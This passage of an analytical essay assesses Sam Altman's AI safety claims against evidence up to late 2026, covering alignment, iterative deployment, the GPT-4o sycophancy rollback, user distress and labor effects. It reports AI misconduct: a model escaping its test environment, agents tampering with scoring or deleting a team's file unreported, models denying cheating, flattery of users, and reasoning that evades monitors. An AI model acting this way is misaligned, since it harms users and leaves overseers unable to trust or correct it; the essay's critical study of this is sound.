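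Mowshowitz's review includes an argument about this between two people who work on AI risk. Eli Lifland was more concerned that nobody could align a superintelligence with any goal than that people could align it only with short-term goals. Jeffrey Ladish answered that Altman's target "doesn't seem wrong", although he considered Altman wildly optimistic. He reasoned that anyone who can align an AI with a long-term goal can already align it with some goal, so solving Altman's version of the problem also solves Lifland's. Lifland replied that the example still gives the wrong impression. I think both are right. The definition covers deceptive and uncontrollable systems, since nobody could robustly guarantee their behavior, but readers have to infer this.

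### Whether step one is a plan

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Altman proposes to "solve the alignment problem" without discussing how to do it technically. He asks "how the heck do you propose we do that?", especially if the solution has to survive wide distribution. He also thinks the two steps contradict each other. If every AI acts towards what people collectively want, he doesn't see how individual users can have much freedom, and he wants to know who decides what the collective wants. He thinks Altman leaves these questions to "society" and avoids the conversation that Altman himself calls for.

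Altman does leave out a method for solving alignment, and he mentions no research program. OpenAI had created its Superalignment team to work on this problem but dissolved it about a year before he published the essay. The charge of contradiction is less convincing, because freedom within agreed bounds is a coherent idea, even if nobody has set them.

The best reply to Mowshowitz is that Altman puts alignment first and sets a high standard for it. He had strong commercial reasons to start with cheap and widely available superintelligence, but he made that the second step. He could also have asked for AI that is "safe enough", or that follows its user's instructions, either of which would have been much easier to claim as a success later. Because he asked for a robust guarantee, anyone can compare OpenAI's systems with his words and see how far they fall short. A short essay can reasonably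 state the target and leave the method to researchers.

This reply is good but incomplete. Altman says to solve alignment and then focus on making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he doesn't say to solve alignment before building superintelligence. A company could follow both steps exactly and still have an unaligned superintelligence running on its own computers while it worked on the first. He also introduces the steps with "The best path forward might be something like", which makes them a suggestion, not a commitment.

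### The state of alignment in late 2026

Fifteen months after the essay, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to serve on its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was the lead author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences that Altman praises in *Ten years*. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" and says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die.

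He reasons that because developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, an agent could in theory seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, in pursuit of goals that were merely correlated with reward during training. He thinks recent incidents show that this possibility is more than theoretical. He also thinks AI may soon automate AI research, which would make alignment technically harder and failure more harmful.

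Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to an average of roughly 6% a year in the second and third years. He says that the numbers express his subjective beliefs rather than a precise model, and that joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Even so, someone who believed that developers could robustly guarantee alignment would give much lower numbers.

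In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Altman later called the escape the company's biggest single wake-up call.

Tests of more ordinary behavior better show how much progress developers have made. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the company runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file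 that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
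| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's result is good, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't simply train on them. The result fits Pachocki's report that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the same model, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But if real tasks were like the test scenarios, and each carried the same independent 0.8% risk, an agent doing 100 of them would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Altman also wrote that "the whole industry" is building this technology, and some of the industry's models cheat in more than half of their runs.

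Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that such small offenses are worth caring about because the same tendencies could matter much more where the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious misaligned behavior.

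The UK's AI Security Institute had found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that it tested on cybersecurity tasks in July. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs, according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Its finding that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked, reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), is more troubling for anyone who wants a guarantee. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either.

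OpenAI relies heavily on that written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

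Anthropic's behavior also suggests that alignment was still unsolved. The company delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's security and "the quality of its alignment". By late 2026, then, developers had made their models noticeably better behaved, but nobody had met Altman's condition. The tests also deal almost entirely with whether an agent does its task honestly, and barely measure whether it follows what people want collectively or in the long term.

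### Aligned AI beyond human control

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman gave a reason to think that step one wouldn't be enough even if developers completed it and built "perfectly aligned AI". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". To control a system, people must be able to monitor it, understand what it is doing and change its course. They may lose all of these abilities if the system is far smarter than they are, however good its intentions.

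This can be read as a point about evidence. People who can't understand a system can't check that it is aligned, so they would never know if they had reached perfect alignment. A robust guarantee would answer that worry, if anyone could provide one. But Altman and Brockman assume for the sake of argument that the AI is perfectly aligned, so they seem to mean something stronger, that people should keep control for its own sake. A wise and kind regent might govern a country better than its citizens could, but the citizens would still not be in control. The statement opens with OpenAI's core belief that AI should empower people as much as possible and keep them "in control of the future".

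Altman's first step partly covers the problem of keeping people in control. If people really do want to stay in control over the long term, an AI that meets the June 2025 definition would try to keep them there, but it might not succeed. A superintelligence might have to ask people to approve a plan that none of them can follow. It would have to simplify the plan, and its choice of what to leave out could settle the decision before anyone voted, even if it were completely honest and had the best of intentions.

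People might also give up control without any single AI taking it. In his critique of OpenAI's safety philosophy, Mowshowitz argues that even if researchers solved alignment "in every useful sense", competition would push companies and governments to hand more and more authority to AI, because whoever did so would get better results. This could happen even if each system did what its owner wanted. Altman has since acknowledged a similar risk, saying in November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

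*The Gentle Singularity* contains none of this. Altman wrote there that "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go" and that "we are about to find out". Seventeen months later he was asking for limits on how far to go, including for AI that meets all of step one's requirements.

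## The societal condition: gradual release and adaptation

Altman gives a very demanding definition of the technical half of his safety clause but leaves the societal half undefined. He doesn't say what society has to solve, who should solve it, or how anyone could tell that it had been solved.

Readers have to infer what Altman means by the societal condition from his other remarks. In *Reflections*, he calls gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe, partly because it gives society "time to adapt and co-evolve with the technology". In *Three Observations*, he gives the same reason for launching products "early and often". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he says that society adapts quickly and that it should decide the broad bounds within which users are free. On this reading, society has to adapt to AI and set limits on its use, while OpenAI releases its systems slowly enough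 for both to happen.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company statement that Mowshowitz criticized, is more specific about what could go wrong. It lists "societal disruption" as a type of failure separate from misuse and misaligned AI. Its examples are growing social tension and inequality, shifts in a society's dominant values, and authoritarian countries pulling ahead of democracies. Nobody can solve problems like these once and for all, so "solve" was probably the wrong verb for this half of the clause.

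The order of steps in the June 2025 clause is also hard to reconcile with Altman's account of how society adapts. In the clause, he wants to solve the safety issues first, "but then" distribute access to superintelligence widely. In his account of adaptation, though, people learn about AI by using it, which they can't do until somebody distributes it. The two are consistent only if people can learn what they need from weaker systems before superintelligence arrives.

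### Release as a loop

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system and watches how people use it. When something goes wrong, the developer corrects the system, while users change their habits and governments change their rules. The developer then releases a more capable system and repeats the process.

Altman described a version of this approach before ChatGPT existed. In April 2022, he announced the image generator DALL·E 2 as a "research launch" and said he hoped to launch it as a product that summer. He wanted to work out with researchers and artists how to limit the harms, and to give people time to adapt. The cycle of release and adjustment ran much faster with the video app Sora, which OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025. Within four days, Altman had promised rights holders more control over how the app used their fictional characters. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed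 the issue at length before the launch, but that with a product in people's hands it could "do more than just theorize".

OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can learn little from today's systems except caution, which is why the company at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. OpenAI argues that if progress is this gradual, experience with each system is the best preparation for the next, so releasing AI helps safety.

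The argument for gradual release is strong for ordinary faults. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. There is about a 37% chance that it would harm nobody in a trial of 1,000 people, and a developer could easily overlook a single case. Among ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users in January 2025, the same fault would harm 300,000 people, and many of them would complain. Laboratory tests also can't cover uses that nobody at the company has thought of.

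The same calculation supports Altman's warning in *The Gentle Singularity* about small misalignments. The harm happens before the complaints arrive. The amount of harm depends on the number of users, the share affected and how long the fault lasts. A developer can reduce it by starting with fewer users or correcting faults sooner.

For the loop to keep people safe, somebody has to notice the harm, the developer has to be able to reverse it, and the correction has to arrive before the harm spreads too far. How quickly it arrives depends on who makes it. A company can replace a model over a weekend, but a legislature may need years to pass a law and a worker may need years to retrain, and Altman uses "co-evolve" for all three.

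### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six weeks before Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, his company had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

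OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to improve the model's memory and its access to recent information. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

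An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The two answers tie at 37.5%, so a fairly small change in weighting around that point would be enough to reverse the model's behavior.

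Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behavior mostly looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users and included no measure of sycophancy that could stop a launch. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

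This comparison was a poor safeguard against flattery in particular, because a model that has learned to win people's approval will do well on a test of whether they approve of it. The comparison relied on usage patterns, which of two answers people preferred, and the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had helped cause the problem.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, about five days after the rollout began. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it made a partial fix by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat problems of personality and behavior as grounds for stopping a launch, even when it can't measure them exactly.

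Few failures would be easier for the loop to correct than this one, because the change was sudden enough for users to notice and OpenAI still had the old model on its own computers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and if each had made the model only slightly more flattering, users might never have noticed. Restoring the old model couldn't undo anything people had done on the updated model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led 0.1% of them into a bad decision, that would be 500,000 people. OpenAI published no estimate of the actual number with its account.

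The episode supports gradual release less clearly than it first seems. Real use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed, but some testers had already thought something was off. OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch by giving their opinion more weight.

The update, which Altman doesn't mention in *The Gentle Singularity*, would also have been a better example of misalignment than the essay's social media feed. Like a feed, it gave people what they liked in the moment at the expense of what was good for them.

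### Users in distress

In its account of the April update, OpenAI also described a problem that had developed more slowly. It said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use needed great care. Here the co-evolution that Altman hopes for had made the system riskier, because a fault in ChatGPT could do more harm as people trusted it more with their troubles.

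In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of users who show various signs of serious distress in a given week. It also estimated how well the August and October versions of the company's GPT-5 model handled difficult test conversations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The third share can be converted the same way.

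| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People | Acceptable answers in hard tests, August | Acceptable answers in hard tests, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

These shares are close to the 0.1% in the example above, but they include people who seem to be in distress for any reason, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. The same person can also appear in more than one row. Detection is difficult because the signs are so rare. OpenAI points out that even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

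OpenAI gives only relative figures, though the share of distressed users who got a bad answer would be a better measure of safety. It estimates that its update reduced unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% for conversations about severe mental illness and about suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The percentages in the table come from conversations that OpenAI chose because models tend to fail on them, so they don't describe typical use.

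Still, the 27% is a bad result for a system that was already in public use. OpenAI had written in May that such conversations needed great care, yet in August its new model handled most of the hardest ones about psychosis and mania badly. By October, it handled nearly all of them well. The loop produced real progress, but it took months instead of days and came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

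Later updates can protect other people, but some of the harm may be impossible to reverse. The Australian Psychological Society's article also mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview from the same month, Altman called psychosis linked to chatbots "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". He said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT over the summer in response, which annoyed most of its users, and described this as something "you learn as you go". He was more worried about a harm that is much harder to see. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, the model might subtly convince everybody of something without anyone intending it.

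Altman's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience people are hard to persuade. He may be right, but iterative deployment would be a poor way to test this. Researchers usually detect an influence by comparing people exposed to it with people who aren't, and if everyone used the same model, there would be no unexposed group. Users might not complain either, because people who have changed their minds usually think their new opinion is correct.

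### How quickly people adapt

Altman is most confident about adaptation when he writes about work. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects people whose jobs disappear to "figure out new things to do and new things to want", and he cites job change after the industrial revolution as a good recent example. It is good evidence that people eventually find new work, but weaker evidence that they adapt quickly, since the change took generations.

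The American labor market in late 2026 gives Altman some support. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment was only 4.0%, and there was no sign of mass layoffs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in AI even helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. It also quotes an economist who called the figures "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted work already had it.

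The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it fell when people left the labor force. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Hourly pay rose 3% in 12 months while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less than a year before. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of retirement, immigration, interest rates and other factors.

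Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate, it would have about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the 1.5 million shortfall comes mostly from workers who were never hired, rather than from layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

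A lack of hiring hurts people at the start of their careers most. *1m+ missing jobs* also reported that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but barely changed across the whole economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because many adapted by moving into lower-paying sectors.

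Workers report milder effects. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The results surprised Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist. They fit Altman's view that new work appears as old work disappears, but 3% of the sample is only about 38 people. The question about lost jobs also misses the problem that the Burning Glass researchers describe, because it doesn't count graduates who haven't been hired.

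The larger changes may still be ahead. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers, and possibly as many as 16 million, may need to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Retraining an office clerk as a nurse, for example, takes longer than OpenAI takes to release a new model.

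Altman acknowledges in *Three Observations* that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. He also expects a richer world to consider policies that it couldn't afford before. Irwin and Brown reported one such proposal from Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling's plan so far exists only as an essay, while the graduates in the Census study are already looking for work.

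Altman's case for quick adaptation in the June 2025 essay rests mostly on people having got used to AI. After "some initial shock", he writes, they stop being amazed by what it can do and start wanting more. This is true, but people can get used to a technology long before they know how to protect themselves from it. Social media feeds, his own example, became a daily habit within a few years, but people are still arguing about what to do about them.

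### Who sets the broad bounds

*The Gentle Singularity* leaves it to society to decide how much freedom users should have, but in practice OpenAI makes most of that decision in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the results.

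On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so 80% would be good but less impressive than it sounds. The rankings also depended on how a model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI admits that a different model might have interpreted it differently.

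A sample of 1,000 can be large enough for an opinion poll, but the study has more serious weaknesses than its size. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. They judged each case separately, so they didn't have to weigh, for instance, adults' access to erotica against children's safety. OpenAI never asked them afterward whether they supported the changes it drew from their answers.

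OpenAI always made the final decision. Its staff or models turned the answers into proposals, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its wording on political content. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, although participants supported allowing both.

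OpenAI had good reasons to refuse the first of these. It was worried about mass political persuasion, a danger that someone ranking four answers to a single prompt has no reason to think about. A consultation that binds the company to whatever participants prefer could be worse than one that doesn't. But if OpenAI can overrule the public whenever it judges that it has a good reason, then society is only advising on bounds that OpenAI sets.

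Within weeks, in October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic content for adults. Altman answered critics by saying that the company is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Participants had wanted this change, so the announcement followed public opinion in a way. But Altman's account of it to Cowen doesn't sound much like a social decision. He said he had "kind of dashed this tweet off and closed my computer", and hadn't expected anyone to mind.

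OpenAI has continued the work since then. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that records both people's preferences and the values behind them, so that others can see why a group liked one answer more than another. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it revises the Model Spec "in the spirit of iterative deployment" and is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of AI. Better evidence of what people want would better inform OpenAI's decisions, but the company would still be the one making them.

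Elected governments in the United States have set few bounds of their own. Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by December 2026, though the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. In California, SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These last two laws govern what developers must disclose and report, and leave them to decide how a model should answer most requests.

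Ball, writing for himself on OpenAI's staff blog, accepts that a "small but serious category of risks" needs collective action but wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible. This fits Altman's emphasis on the word "broad". Under this approach, society would leave most decisions to users and the companies that build the models unless it had a strong reason to step in.

### Failures that allow no second try

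Iterative deployment is weakest where a single failure can cause irreversible harm. In *Our principles*, Altman gives the example of a very capable model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. If somebody used such a model to start a pandemic, the disease would keep spreading even if the developer withdrew the model the same day. He therefore wants society to have defenses that work against any pathogen. These would have to be in place before the release, because people can't learn to build them from the release itself.

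A developer can also lose the ability to correct a system. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't replace those copies. In *Three Observations*, Altman still expects that OpenAI will need to open-source more.

More capable AI causes a further problem because the loop relies on a system's past behavior to predict what it will do next. A system that behaved well only while people could still correct it would produce good results at every stage, and each one would encourage the developer to release something stronger. The danger can also begin before release. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 had never reached the public, so there was no gradual release to learn from.

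OpenAI recognized part of this before Altman wrote *The Gentle Singularity*. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says that some failures could mean an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and that the risks of a model may one day outweigh its benefits. In that case, the company might test the model only in secure settings, give it only to trusted users, or release only the tools it develops. These precautions are sensible, but each reduces what OpenAI can learn from public use, so iterative deployment can contribute less to safety as systems become more dangerous.

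Altman's position has become more cautious. In January 2025, he called gradual release "the best way to make an AI system safe". In April 2026, he still described iterative deployment as one of the most important things OpenAI had worked out, and traced it to the company's misplaced worry about GPT-2. But he added, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy", and said that OpenAI also has to make its systems safe and keep working on alignment. GPT-2 was a very weak model by 2026 standards, so we can infer almost nothing about superintelligence from the fact that its release did little harm.

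In the same text, he wrote that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to AI labs. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure they have "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". This goes well beyond the June 2025 essay because it makes an unsolved societal problem a possible reason to stop. Altman doesn't say how serious the problem would have to be, or who would decide when it was sufficiently solved.

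## The trade-off between safety and individual empowerment

Fourteen months before Altman wrote that unsolved problems might be a reason for OpenAI to pause, he described safety in *Three Observations* as something to weigh against other goods. In one of the two sentences where he did so, he wrote that many people at OpenAI expect they will need to give users more control over AI, "including open-sourcing more", and accept trade-offs between safety and individual empowerment. He uses "empowerment" to mean giving individual users more capability and more freedom in using AI.

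Altman probably chose "many of us" over "we" deliberately. Days earlier, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he had said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights. In the same remark, which the developer Simon Willison saved on his blog, Altman admitted that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

In the other sentence, Altman first concedes that OpenAI never wants to be reckless and that some limits for the sake of AGI safety will be unpopular. He then commits the company to "trending more towards individual empowerment" as AGI gets closer, adding that "the other likely path we can see" is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. He could have used the same facts to concede the value of freedom and commit OpenAI to trending towards safety.

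A trend toward individual empowerment is compatible with many levels of restriction. If OpenAI was too restrictive in early 2025, someone who cared a great deal about safety could still have wanted it to loosen its restrictions. But Altman links the trend to the approach of AGI, which needs further argument because more capable AI can do more harm as well as more good.

A toy model shows what the argument would have to establish. Let e be users' freedom, from 0 to 1. B is the benefit to users, K is the danger of concentrated power that their freedom prevents, and H is the harm from misuse and accidents. Suppose the net value of freedom is (B + K)e − He², where the harm grows with the square of e because a developer grants the safest freedoms first. The best level of freedom is then (B + K)/(2H).

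| | B | K | H | Best level of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Stronger AI, everything doubles | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Stronger AI, harm grows faster | 6 | 2 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Stronger AI, danger of concentrated power grows fastest | 6 | 18 | 16 | 0.75 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that more capable AI doesn't by itself justify more freedom. Altman is right about the trend only if B and K together grow faster than H. His only argument for it is the clause about surveillance, which is a claim about K, and he doesn't say how fast H grows.

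### A balance or a first step

In the June 2025 essay, Altman wants the safety issues solved, "but then" wants superintelligence widely distributed. This order treats safety as a step to finish first, so no amount of cheap access can make up for skipping it. If safety and empowerment were instead goods to balance, enough extra empowerment could make up for a loss of safety.

The two rules are compatible if they apply to different things. Alignment could be a requirement to meet before release, as working brakes are for a car. The rules on what users may do with an aligned system could then trade safety against freedom, as a speed limit trades safety against travel time. The second step Altman proposed in June, which gives users a lot of freedom within broad bounds, fits this reading.

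The timing is harder to reconcile. In February, Altman expected users' freedom to grow on the way to AGI, quite possibly before anyone had solved alignment. In June, he put solving alignment before wide distribution. Both can be right only if developers withhold anything too dangerous until alignment is solved. That requires a threshold of capability above which alignment has to come first, and Altman doesn't give one in either essay.

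The idea of a balance also fits some dangers much better than others. Letting users ask any question about chemistry helps both students and poisoners, so a developer has to choose between freedom and safety. But an AI system that has escaped human control doesn't empower anyone, and accepting more of that risk gives users no lasting freedom.

### The futures Altman leaves out

Altman calls mass surveillance the other *likely* path, which leaves room for less likely ones, but he doesn't describe any. He leaves out the possibility that people lose control of AI, that individuals use their new freedom to cause a disaster, or that a company gains the power he fears a government would have. He also leaves out a more ordinary future in which democracies restrict dangerous AI by law, as they already do with medicines and aircraft, and remain democracies.

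Mowshowitz, who reviewed the essay soon after it appeared, objected most strongly that Altman doesn't mention losing control of AI, even to dismiss it. He took the essay to mean that safety precautions would hand the future to authoritarians. He warned that if people treat every effective form of coordination as tyranny, they will have no way to stop a race that endangers all of them. Altman also promises everyone "unlimited genius" by 2035, and Mowshowitz asked what would happen when people use their geniuses against each other.

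Mowshowitz was less fair to the passage about unpopular decisions, which he read as an admission that OpenAI would build AGI against the public's wishes. The passage is most naturally read as being about safety limits that users will dislike, such as refusing requests or holding back a model. But he was right about the omission, which matters to the argument because the appeal of more freedom in the essay comes largely from Altman's comparison with a police state.

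Altman changed the comparison in *Our principles*, from April 2026, where he contrasts power held "in a decentralized way by people" with power held by "a small handful of companies", presumably including OpenAI. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that by September he was naming two dangers that could derail AI progress: the concentration of power and losing control of alignment. He had left out the second danger in February 2025.

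### The case for spreading power

Altman's fear of concentrated power is still reasonable. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers, clerks and many others to cooperate, and those people can refuse. A government that could do most of their work with AI would have much less to fear from refusals.

AI could quickly make mass surveillance much cheaper. A government would need 6.25 million people working eight-hour shifts to listen to one hour of conversation a day from each of 50 million citizens. Suppose AI could do the same job for $1 per citizen per day, or about $18 billion a year. If prices fell tenfold every 12 months, as Altman expects in the same essay, the annual bill would be about $180 million two years later. A regime that used this surveillance to detect all opposition early might be very hard to remove.

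Safety rules can concentrate power too, even when everyone means well. If only three companies may run the strongest models, those three decide who gets to use them. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...*, reported that Altman made a similar argument in an August podcast interview. Altman said he worried about losing control of AI, but also about people so frightened of it that they would trade "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley interpreted this as a criticism of Amodei, who wants more government regulation.

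Altman made the strongest version of his case in June 2026, in *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more people can then help to make society resilient. They compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial after societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driver's licenses and crash tests. On this view, empowerment produces safety instead of competing with it, because thousands of independent people can look for security flaws and build defenses, and no single company's mistake determines the outcome for everyone. Altman and Pachocki also want the world to be able to slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up.

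This is a much better argument than the one in *Three Observations*, but it works best for dangers that do a little harm at a time. Societies could learn from car crashes because each one killed only a few people. Suppose 100 million people had an AI that could design a pandemic, and one in 10 million of them wanted to start one. Defenders would vastly outnumber those ten attackers, but might still need months to make a vaccine.

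Wide access is also different from widely held power. People can use a model on OpenAI's computers only as long as OpenAI allows it. The same would probably be true of the "compute budget" that Altman suggests giving everyone on Earth. Publishing a model's weights hands over control, and OpenAI did this with two models in August 2025.

### The open-weight models of August 2025

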